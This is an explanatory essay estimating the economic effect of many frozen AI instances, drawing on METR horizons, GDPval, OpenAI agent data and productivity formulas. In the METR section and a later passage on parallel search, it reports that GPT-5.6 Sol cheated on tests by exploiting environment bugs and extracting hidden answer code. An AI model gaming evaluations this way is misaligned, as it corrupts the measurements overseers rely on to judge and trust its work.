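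Bricken said that office jobs should be automated within five years even if AI progress stopped and developers had to teach the models every task separately. Douglas added that the existing algorithms were enough if developers had enough of the right kinds of data. Developers could record how people do each job on their computers and train a model on the recordings. They could then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the results, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely.

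The economic case for automating a job is strongest when the job is common and standardised. Suppose 100,000 people do a job for $50,000 a year each, for a total of $5 billion in wages. A developer that spent $500 million on data and training could recover the money in a year by taking over a tenth of the work, leaving aside the cost of running the instances. But if only 200 people do the job, their wages total $10 million a year, and the same investment would never pay off.

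Douglas and Bricken's argument also holds the algorithms fixed but lets the models learn from further training. A model trained on a million recordings of insurance claims becomes more capable at insurance claims. Without further training, firms can only give the models instructions, documents and examples, and the claim loses most of its support.

Dwarkesh Patel, who conducted the interview, disagreed with his guests. In a post the following month, Patel (2025) estimated that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear if progress stopped. He wrote that models could already do many office tasks tolerably well but did not get better with practice. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get them to tidy transcripts and pick out clips for his podcast, but he still employed people for this because people learned his preferences. A model might pick up his style during a session,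 but it lost nearly all of it when the session ended. He also doubted that training on long tasks would be easy, since a model may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied under the post that a little extra training would probably solve Patel's podcast problem, but that nobody had yet turned this into an easy product. He thought other weaknesses mattered more in many jobs, including software engineering. But he too was sceptical that AI could automate white-collar work on a massive scale without further progress. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was more optimistic, arguing in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that models stuck at roughly their 2025 level would still be transformational, because people would build around what the models could do instead of trying to fit them into jobs designed for humans.

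Developers have since acted as if Douglas and Bricken were at least partly right. By the end of 2025, according to *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), a supply chain of companies was building practice environments in which models learned to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel. Patel considered this a bad sign. He argued that people do not need a special training phase for every program they might use, so if models do, they are still missing something basic.

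Collecting data from real offices has proved harder than Bricken suggested. In 2026 Meta recorded its employees' keystrokes and mouse movements to train AI, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta said in April that models were good at coding but still struggled with things like dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the programme. Some worried about their passwords and immigration documents, and others feared that they were training their replacements. Meta suspended the programme after an engineer found that people across the company could open the recordings, which included private conversations. Meta has not said whether it trained any model on them, so we can't learn much from the episode about how well such training works. But it suggests that the data may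 be hard to get even for a company that owns the computers and employs the people.

The best evidence for the claim comes from programming, where agents already finish many day-long jobs. Douglas said that models were good at software because the internet is full of code. Programs are also easy to test, and few other office jobs have both advantages. Clancy argued in 2023 that much of the economy's work is hard to turn into data and that an AI might have to learn some jobs as slowly as an apprentice. AI progress did not stop in 2025, and the agents of 2026 use better models than the ones Douglas and Bricken were discussing. The agents' success therefore cannot show what the older algorithms would have achieved with more data.

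On-the-job learning would reduce the need for all this data. Douglas predicted early in 2026 that it would be "solved in a satisfying way" that year, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026). Patel wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site in December 2025 that developers would probably release an early version in 2026, but that matching how well people learn on the job might take another 5 to 10 years.

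Even Douglas did not think automating office work would make people much richer straight away. He described a "pretty terrible decade" in which many people have lost their jobs, but there are too few robots to build more houses and AI has not yet produced new medicines. Patel thought the average person might do better, because abundant AI labour would make physical work more valuable and raise its wages. In the table's model, if office work were a quarter of all work and everyone who lost an office job found a physical one, a billion instances would raise output to 1.6 times its present level.

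## How much work can current models finish without a person?

By the best-known measure, frontier models can complete about half of the self-contained software tasks that would take a skilled person a working week. They do worse on jobs that come up inside an organisation. Without human help, OpenAI's agents finish less than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that the company's own researchers give them. Such failures would limit what a billion instances could add, because a person has to notice each one and fix it or redo the work.

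### Self-contained tasks

METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task that the model can complete with a given probability. The length is the time a human expert needs. An agent that succeeds is typically several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how this works for a suite of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to do most of the tasks, and it recorded their times. An agent attempts each task six times, and software scores the results. METR then fits a curve of the form

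p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the probability that the agent succeeds, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and k measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes in early 2025, and that the horizons of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Progress then sped up. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later.

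By then METR was running out of hard tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cheating made the results even harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes exploited bugs in the test environment instead of solving the task. In one case it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider any of these figures reliable.

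In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presented METR's results from a new suite that has much longer tasks and some that require judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish (their time horizon) is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year. However, METR had to estimate how long most tasks in the new suite take people, because so few people had done them.

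The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human completion times contain an error as large as the differences between individual people. In that case, a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Doublings also do not all represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found from 228 tasks and 26 models that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

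The models did much worse on the tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving at both kinds of work. A year earlier METR rated every model's test designs "clearly below the bar", and this time it rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". There are too few such tasks to tell yet how fast this ability is growing.

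### Work closer to a job

GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025, covers a much wider range of office work. Its tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other people in the same occupation compared the model's result with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert on just under half of the tasks. Three months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so on about 71%. But each task comes with full instructions and all the necessary files, and the model makes only one attempt. GDPval therefore leaves out much of office work, such as working out what a client wants and revising a draft after a meeting.

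The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published a month after GDPval, tests AI agents on whole freelance projects. Its 240 projects include architectural drawings, animations, games and data analysis. Freelancers had already completed them all, taking a median of 11.5 hours per project. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would consider the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects, and agents often delivered damaged files or unfinished work. Even this test excludes projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team.

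These scores are over a year old and are a poor guide to the agents of late 2026, but comparing them is still informative. In the same autumn, the best AI systems matched experts on nearly half of one set of professional tasks and on 2.5% of another. The results depended on the length of the projects, the types of file they required and how complete the work had to be.

OpenAI's data on its own staff come closer to real employment, because the researchers choose the tasks and need the results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded. In the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. In a second report under the same title in November, OpenAI estimated how often agents succeeded with no intervention at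 all. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also varied widely by type of work. It was 79% for watching training runs for problems but 25% for writing the code that runs models for users.

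A curve of METR's form through the two October figures reaches 50% success at about 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes. The working week in METR's results is nearly twenty times as long as the first figure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar comparison at 80% success, using horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's data were 33 and 41 times as long. The paper concludes that forecasts built on METR's chart greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice.

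The comparison probably overstates the gap. A researcher may step in because the goal has changed, or may assign a task that turns out to be impossible, and OpenAI would not count either as a success without intervention. Naam also had no METR measurements for some of the models and inferred their horizons from an index of other benchmarks. On the other hand, OpenAI's researchers may have learned which tasks to hand over, which would explain some of the improvement since March.

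Agents can be very valuable even if they often fail when working alone. In October, the typical OpenAI researcher's agent use would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices, and agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, and the same researchers still had to supervise the agents and complained of poor judgment and "AI slop".

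METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do an eight-hour working day. Its tasks come with clear instructions and a definite measure of success, whereas most jobs involve dealing with other people and deciding what needs doing. In METR's early research, agents did worse on the messier tasks. In later work, their performance fell substantially when METR judged the result as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests, since code can pass every test and still be too poorly documented for a colleague to maintain.

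### Errors and the cost of checking

Long jobs also give an agent more chances to go wrong. If a job has n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability r, the job succeeds with probability r^n.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Real agents can do better because they notice and correct some of their mistakes. Suppose an agent makes an error in 1% of steps but fixes nine out of ten of those errors. Only 0.1% of steps then leave a lasting error, and a 100-step job succeeds 90% of the time instead of 37%. This helps explain why agents are so good at programming, where they can run the code to see whether it works. A mistake in negotiating a lease, by contrast, may not come to light for years.

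If the agent cannot find its own mistakes, a person has to. Consider a three-hour task that agents finish 46% of the time, as at OpenAI. If checking the result takes half an hour and the person redoes every failed task from scratch, the average human time is

0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.1 hours

which saves 29%. If agents succeeded 90% of the time, it would fall to 0.8 hours. But if checking took an hour and a half, using the agent at a 46% success rate would take longer than doing the task by hand. Failed attempts are often partly usable, so the real saving may be larger, as long as the checker does not miss anything.

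A billion instances would work as many hours as 4.2 billion full-time workers, which would greatly increase the amount of output people have to check. If checking took a tenth of the time needed to do the work, it would occupy 420 million people full time, about 12% of the world's workforce. Firms would skip checks where mistakes do little harm, but not in surgery or bank accounting. Even AI-written mathematics needs review. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing them because of a sign error, and it revised 14 others that day.

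People could check less of a model's work if it reliably answered "I don't know" instead of guessing when it lacked the information. Leading models differ widely in how often they guess, which suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce guessing. If a model guesses often, a firm can't skip checking an answer just because it sounds confident.

### Learning on the job

A new employee also makes mistakes, but the employer expects fewer of them after six months. Dwarkesh Patel, who still employs people for podcast work that models can do tolerably well, thinks this ability to improve on the job is the main thing models lack. In his 2025 post, he argued that people's value comes less from raw intellect than from their ability to build up context, study their own failures and find small improvements as they practise. He compared instructing a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each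 student away after the first mistake and giving the next one a page of notes.

METR warns that its two-hour tasks should be compared to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours, since someone who already knows the project may need much less time. By that comparison, a billion frozen instances would resemble a billion skilled contractors on their first day. They would still be useful, and some jobs need little more. For example, translating a manual requires less knowledge of the firm than managing its largest customer.

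One reply to Patel is that an instance can get the context it needs for a job by reading. Models can take in very long texts, so an operator could supply years of emails, meeting notes and corrected drafts at the start of each session. But the agent rereads this record at every step, which can be expensive. At Claude Fable 5.2's price for cached input, a million-token record costs $0.20 a step, or $20 an hour at 100 steps an hour. A firm might pay that to support an engineer but not a clerk who earns $10 an hour.

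Memory tools are a cheaper approach, in which an instance writes what it has learned in files and later instances look up the parts they need. This works well for facts and stated preferences, such as which clients want a printed invoice. Patel doubts that it can capture know-how that people find hard to put into words. An experienced editor, for example, can tell that a clip will bore listeners but may not be able to write a rule for it. Patel allows that fields like programming may be an exception, because most of the work is already text.

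Operators could also train the model further on each job, which would change its weights and might give it skills that notes cannot. Training a small add-on to the weights for each firm would cost less than training a whole new model, and many firms could share the same chips. Getting enough data would be harder. One comment from a manager may be enough to correct an employee, but training usually needs many graded examples, and few offices produce those for every task. A model trained this way would no longer be strictly frozen, although its general abilities might stay the same.

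These remedies may be good enough for a large share of office work. They would help less in jobs where the important knowledge changes every week or nobody has written it down.

### What more copies add

A billion copies can try many approaches to a problem at once. If each copy succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n copies succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If each copy has a 10% chance, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 99.5%.

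Copies of the same model tend to fail at the same tasks, so running more of them helps less than it would if their failures were independent. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded in every attempt at about a third, failed in every attempt at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running more copies and keeping the best result would have raised its success rate from about half to two thirds. METR made only a few attempts at each task, so thousands of copies might solve some of the tasks that GPT-5 always failed.

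The operator must be able to recognise rare successes to benefit from them. If one attempt in 10,000 is correct and an automatic check wrongly accepts 1% of the bad ones, about 101 attempts will pass, and 100 of those will be wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour in METR's tests suggests that the problem could be worse than chance errors, because copies searching for anything that passes will also find ways to cheat. Parallel search is therefore most valuable where checks are nearly perfect, as with computer-checked mathematical proofs.

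Copies can also specialise, with one instance writing a report, another checking its facts and a third criticising it. Two checkers that each miss 10% of errors would together miss only 1% if they were independent, but two copies with the same blind spots might still miss nearly 10%. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania, used AI critics, fact-checkers and judges in projects with Claude Fable 5.2. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) reports that they found errors and proposed fixes, but none assessed whether the work was too long, repetitive or dull, so Mollick had to judge that himself.

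Shared weaknesses matter more as the number of copies grows. An accountant who misreads a new tax rule harms a few dozen clients, and other accountants are likely to notice, but every instance of a model may make the same mistake on the same day. Firms can reduce this risk by having another developer's model check the work, though the two models would still share some weaknesses because developers train them on much of the same text.

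Coordination is a separate difficulty. If each manager can direct ten workers, an organisation of a billion workers needs nine layers of management and about 111 million managers. If the managers at each layer passed on 95% of what mattered in their instructions, 63% would reach the workers. But most instances would probably work for separate firms that trade with one another, as people do, rather than for one organisation.

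The economist Alex Imas and co-authors argue that the economic effects of AI depend on how well it performs individual tasks and how well it coordinates work within firms, EconoTimes reports. Once AI is competent at individual tasks such as writing and coding, wages and prices may change gradually and work may shift between people and machines, but the structure of industries stays much the same. Companies become harder to manage as they grow, and AI agents that coordinated well could let them become much larger. Imas and co-authors think that if AI reached this level of coordination, employment, wages and market concentration could change abruptly.

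Frontier models can now competently do many programming tasks and some office tasks, but there is much less evidence that they can coordinate a firm. More than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers run at least four agents at once at their daily peak, but people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work in August 2026, very little of it was high-level planning.

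## How much productivity do task-by-task estimates predict?

Models like those of 2026 could raise US productivity by roughly 2 to 13% once firms use them wherever it is profitable, and by about 5% under mid-range assumptions. Making AI work very cheap, as a billion instances might, could double the 5% estimate. These estimates come from a formula with four inputs. Economists who agree on the formula have chosen inputs that give results differing by a factor of ten or more.

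### Hulten's theorem

Suppose bookkeeping makes up 5% of an economy's costs and a new tool makes it 20% cheaper. The economy can then produce the same goods for 1% less, or about 1% more goods with the same labour and capital. This is an application of a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. For many tasks at once, it reads

TFP gain ≈ s₁ × c₁ + s₂ × c₂ + …

where s is a task's share of all costs and c is the proportion by which its cost falls. The theorem does not depend on how the tasks fit together, as long as markets are efficient and doubling every input doubles output.

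The formula holds only for small changes, because a task's share of costs changes as the task gets cheaper. If bookkeeping becomes 90% cheaper and firms do no more of it than before, it shrinks from 5% of costs to about 0.5%. Another 90% cut then saves only a tenth as much as the first, but the formula counts both cuts equally if it still uses the old share. For large savings, economists therefore need to know how easily firms can substitute one task for another. The error is minor for moderate savings. In one scenario for 2030, Korinek and colleagues get a TFP gain of 3.2% from the formula and 2.9% from their full model.

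### From 0.7% to 6.8%

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu applied the theorem to AI in 2024, in a working paper that a journal published the following year. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates the gain over ten years as

TFP gain ≈ exposed share × profitable share × saving × labour share

The exposed share is the part of GDP that comes from tasks AI could speed up considerably. Acemoglu took a figure of 19.9% from ratings of what language models could do. The profitable share is the fraction of those tasks for which AI would be worth its cost. The 23% that Acemoglu used comes from a study of computer vision, which found that US firms would save money by automating only 23% of the visual tasks that AI could do. The saving is 27%, the average from two trials, one with customer service staff and one with writers. The last input is there because AI saves labour but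 not the cost of the buildings and machines that the tasks also require. Multiplying the four gives

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

or about 0.7% over ten years. AI reaches less than 5% of the economy in this calculation and cuts costs there by about 14%.

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula and got 6.8%, or 0.68 percentage points a year. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online tool that lets readers try their own inputs, compares the two calculations:

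| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Profitable share | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving per task | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

The exposed share matters most. Replacing only that input in Acemoglu's calculation raises the result to 2.0%, while replacing only the profitable share gives 1.4% and replacing only the saving gives 1.0%.

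It is also the input with the weakest support. Aghion and Bunel took the 60% from a study that rated the abilities a job requires instead of its individual tasks. That study did not report a share of GDP, so they assumed it would be similar. A 40% saving is also probably too high for such a broad definition of exposure, because the trials tested work that suits language models, such as drafting text and writing code, and AI would probably help less with the additional tasks.

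Aghion and Bunel have a better case on profitability. Acemoglu's 23% is based on prices at the time, and the vision study also projected what would happen if AI became cheaper. If costs fell 22% a year, which is Aghion and Bunel's estimate for computing, about half of the exposed tasks would be profitable within ten years, rising to about 80% if costs fell 50% a year.

Aghion and Bunel's 40% saving comes from adding a third trial, in which programmers became 56% more productive. Acemoglu had left it out because he considered the programming task too narrow. Combining the lowest values they considered plausible gives 0.07 percentage points a year, the same as Acemoglu's result, and combining the highest gives 1.24.

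As a check, they looked at earlier technologies. AI would add 0.8 percentage points to annual productivity growth if it matched the digital boom in the US around 2000, and 1.3 points if it matched electricity in Europe in the 1920s. This comparison assumes that AI is as important as those technologies, which is a large part of what the task-based estimates are meant to measure.

### What newer models change

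All the trials behind these two estimates used models from 2023 or earlier. Newer evidence is most plentiful for the saving per task. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports a trial in which more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers worked with one of 13 models or without AI. Those with AI completed 81% more paid work per minute. Merali puts this result into Acemoglu's formula and predicts a productivity gain of about 20% over ten years.

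Much of that increase comes from two other assumptions. Merali treats all exposed tasks as profitable, which by itself multiplies Acemoglu's result by 4.3. The calculation also assumes that better models will keep cutting the time per task by 8% a year, so that the average gain over the decade is 175%. If the models are frozen at the level of the trial, the 81% stays where it is and the result falls to

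0.199 × 0.81 × 0.57 = 9.2%

Even that is too high, because the formula overstates large gains. Someone who completes 81% more work per minute needs 33 minutes for a task that used to take an hour, a cut of only 45%. The two percentages are nearly the same for a small gain, but here using 81% instead of 45% almost doubles the result. If each task keeps its share of total costs as it gets cheaper, the right number is the natural logarithm of 1.81, or 0.59. Using it lowers Merali's estimate for frozen models to 6.7%, almost the same as Aghion and Bunel's.

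In November 2025, Anthropic estimated a much larger saving from 100,000 conversations with Claude. Claude estimated how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took with Claude. On average the time fell by 80%, a fivefold speedup, whose natural logarithm is 1.6. If the whole US economy adopted such models over ten years and they never improved, labour productivity growth would rise by 1.8 percentage points a year and TFP growth by about 1.1.

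This is one of the few published estimates that explicitly assumes frozen models, but its inputs are doubtful. Claude's estimates of how long software tasks took correlated with the actual times nearly as well as the developers' own estimates did, but the conversations don't show how long people spent checking or rewriting Claude's work afterward. People also tend to use Claude for tasks they expect it to do well, and the calculation applies the time savings from those uses every time the same task is done anywhere in the economy.

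In January 2026, Anthropic revised the estimate by multiplying the savings by Claude's success rate on each task. This reduced the gain in labour productivity from 1.8 points a year to 1.2 for chat users and 1.0 for businesses that connect their own software to Claude. Allowing for tasks that the same jobs require but AI does not speed up reduced it further, to between 0.6 and 0.8. The result also depends heavily on which tasks are included. Anthropic counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in a million conversations. If it had counted tasks appearing as few as 15 times, the estimate would have been about 5 points a year.

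Adhikari (2026), in *AI Economics*, notes that Anthropic's estimate is about 16 times Acemoglu's, although both find that the tasks AI can affect account for 18 to 20% of wages. Adhikari attributes the gap to speed, since workers became 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast in experiments but 9 to 12 times as fast in Anthropic's usage data. Adoption must also explain some of the gap, because Anthropic assumes that everyone will use AI for the tasks in its data, whereas Acemoglu counts only the 23% of affected tasks where using AI would be profitable.

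Korinek and colleagues, whose paper the Anthropic Institute published, assume a logarithmic gain of 0.30 to 0.45 for mid-2026, about a quarter of the 1.6 from the savings in the conversations. They base this range on trials and on firms that use AI the most. It is more sensible for a forecast because it includes the time people spend checking and making corrections.

There is less new evidence on exposure. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) estimates that 40% of US labour income is exposed, almost twice Acemoglu's figure. But it uses an updated version of the same task ratings, so the increase mostly reflects a different way of counting rather than better models. Korinek and colleagues use exposure figures of 20, 30 and 50% in their three scenarios for 2030, which covers most of the range in those ratings.

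The estimate of the profitable share is still based on the vision study. AI prices have fallen much faster than in that study's most optimistic scenario, in which they halve every year. Halving every year would make AI about a thousand times cheaper in ten years. At the recent pace that Epoch AI measured on benchmarks, the same fall would take less than three years. But firms also pay to install AI and to have people check its work, and these costs fall more slowly. For the profitable share, half is a cautious assumption and 80% is an optimistic one.

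The table combines these inputs. The savings in the last three rows are logarithms.

| Inputs | Exposed | Profitable | Saving | Labour share | TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.7% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% |
| Newer evidence, low | 20% | 50% | 0.30 | 57% | 1.7% |
| Newer evidence, middle | 40% | 50% | 0.45 | 57% | 5.1% |
| Newer evidence, high | 50% | 80% | 0.59 | 57% | 13% |

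The middle estimate is nearly eight times Acemoglu's, although none of its inputs is much more than twice as high as his. The gain happens once, and the usual phrase "over ten years" is only an assumption about how long firms take to achieve it. Once firms have also added capital in proportion, output per worker is about 9% higher.

Very little of this had happened by mid-2026. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI affected 14% of US work, and they assume that people used AI for a tenth of that work. With their figures for savings, 0.30 to 0.45, the formula gives a TFP gain of 0.25 to 0.4% by then.

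### What a billion instances add

If a billion instances competed for work, the price of AI work would fall and more tasks would be worth giving to AI. For example, suppose an instance can do a task that takes a person an hour, but someone on the same wage has to spend 12 minutes checking the result. The table shows how much a firm saves on this task at different AI prices. The highest price, $20, is within the range of what a frontier model might cost for an hour's worth of debugging in late 2026.

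| Hourly wage | AI costs $20 | AI costs $2 | AI is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | Costs more than the person | 60% | 80% |
| $30 | 13% | 73% | 80% |
| $60 | 47% | 77% | 80% |

Cutting the price from $20 to $2 makes AI worth using for the $10-an-hour worker's task and greatly increases the saving on the $30-an-hour worker's. Cutting it from $2 to nothing saves much less, because most of the remaining cost is the checker's pay. When a person does the task with AI's help instead of handing it over, cheaper AI makes even less difference, because the person's time is most of the cost even before the price falls.

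More copies do not make a frozen model capable of new kinds of work, apart from some problems that yield to many attempts at once. The formula therefore has a ceiling. With Acemoglu's other inputs, raising the profitable share from 23% to 100% increases the TFP gain from 0.7 to 2.9%. With the middle inputs from the newer evidence:

| Case | Exposed | Profitable | TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle estimate | 40% | 50% | 5.1% |
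| Cheaper AI | 40% | 80% | 8.2% |
| AI so cheap that every exposed task is profitable | 40% | 100% | 10.3% |
| More capable AI that helps with all cognitive work | 62% | 100% | 16% |

Only the first three rows apply to frozen models. The last row uses the share of US workers in management, professional, sales and office jobs, which Korinek and colleagues treat as the limit of what AI can affect without robots.

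A billion instances would be more than enough to reach the third row. If 40% of the world's work were exposed, that work would occupy about 1.4 billion people, and the instances could do three times that much even at human speed. The extra instances could do more of the same tasks, but they could not take on the other 60%.

The table keeps the saving per task at 0.45, which is too low if instances can do whole tasks and leave only the checking to people. If they saved 80% on every exposed task, and those tasks account for 0.40 × 0.57, or 23%, of all costs, the economy could produce its current output for 18% less. Using the freed labour and capital equally well elsewhere would raise output by 22%. The logarithmic formula gives 37% instead, because it assumes that people buy so much more of the cheaper work that its share of costs does not fall. Hulten's theorem does not apply to savings this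 large, and current agents could not deliver them on many exposed tasks. OpenAI's agents, for example, needed help with more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that its researchers gave them in October 2026.

The formula may also understate the benefit of abundance, because it weights each task by what the economy spends on it today. Work that nobody pays for has no weight. Few tenants hire a lawyer to read a lease, but many might have an instance read it for ten cents. Such uses could become very common with a billion instances, though each is usually worth less to the customer than what a professional charges, or the customer would have paid one already. People who could not afford a lawyer are an important exception.

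Cost would also limit how many instances firms use. If the US estimate applied everywhere, world output would rise by 10%, or about $10 trillion a year. Running a billion frontier agents on the hardware of late 2026 would probably cost more than that. Until running costs fell, firms would therefore use far fewer than a billion, starting with the tasks where agents save the most money.

If firms took ten years to achieve the 10.3% gain, TFP would grow by about one extra percentage point a year, roughly doubling its usual rate. If they took five years, TFP growth would reach about 3% a year and then return to normal. That 3% is the lower end of Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal's threshold for transformative AI.

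## How far does the work AI cannot do hold back the rest?

If a ten-hour trip consists of three hours on a train and seven on a bus, making the train instantaneous would still leave a seven-hour trip. The traveller would cover the distance 1.43 times as fast as before. The bus is a weak link, meaning a necessary step that improves slowly and so limits the whole process.

Firms have weak links too. The Stanford economist Charles Jones gives the example of Apple in a podcast interview that McDowell (2026) introduces. To sell an iPhone, Apple has to design it, obtain the chips, assemble the phones, ship them and repair the ones that break, and trouble at any stage can greatly reduce the value of the rest. If a billion instances made coding and bookkeeping almost free, output would depend more and more on the tasks that people still had to do.

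### When some tasks become free

How much the tasks AI cannot do matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the price of one task falls by 1% relative to another, firms use σ% more of it relative to the other. With σ = 0, firms use tasks in fixed proportions, just as a bus company needs one driver for each bus on the road. With σ between 0 and 1, they use more of the task whose price fell but spend a smaller share of their money on it. With σ above 1, they spend a larger share on it, and plentiful tasks can largely replace scarce ones.

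Suppose output Y comes from a quantity A of tasks that AI can do and a quantity H of tasks that only people can do. The standard formula is

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = a × A^((σ−1)/σ) + h × H^((σ−1)/σ)

where a and h are fixed weights. In a competitive market, the first term's share of the total equals s, the share of all costs that goes to the AI tasks. The second term makes up the remaining 1 − s. When σ is below 1, the exponents are negative, so the first term shrinks to nothing as AI work becomes unlimited. Only the second term is left, and solving for Y shows that output rises by the factor

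(1 − s)^(σ/(σ − 1))

This assumes that labour stays put, so the people whose tasks AI takes over add nothing elsewhere. If they move to the remaining tasks and do them as well as the people already there, H grows by a factor of 1/(1 − s), and output rises by

(1 − s)^(1/(σ − 1))

Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation for unlimited AI used the second formula, with the share of tasks in place of the share of costs.

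With σ = 0.5 and s = 0.3, output rises by a factor of 1.43 if labour stays where it is, the same as in the trip, and by 2.04 if it moves. Spread over a decade, these gains would add about 3.6% or 7.4% a year to output, and then the extra growth would stop. The table gives the factors for other values.

| Cost share, s | σ = 0.3, stays put | σ = 0.3, moves | σ = 0.5, stays put | σ = 0.5, moves | σ = 0.75, stays put | σ = 0.75, moves |
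|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.08 |
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.16 | 1.11 | 1.23 | 1.37 | 1.52 |
| 30% | 1.17 | 1.66 | 1.43 | 2.04 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2.7 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

Many of these gains are far larger than the 10% that the task-by-task formula gave when every exposed task was profitable. In that estimate AI mostly made people faster, whereas here it does the tasks itself, at no cost.

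The formulas also leave out capital. An office worker who becomes a builder needs tools and a van, so the gain from changing jobs would be smaller until firms had bought them. The formulas also omit new products and any help AI gives people with the remaining tasks, which would make the total gain larger.

A limited increase in AI work can produce most of the gain that unlimited AI work would. With σ = 0.5, s = 0.3 and workers staying in their current tasks, ten times as much AI work raises output by a factor of 1.37, and a hundred times as much raises it by 1.42, while unlimited AI work would raise it by 1.43. So if tasks are strong complements, increasing the number of instances soon adds little to output.

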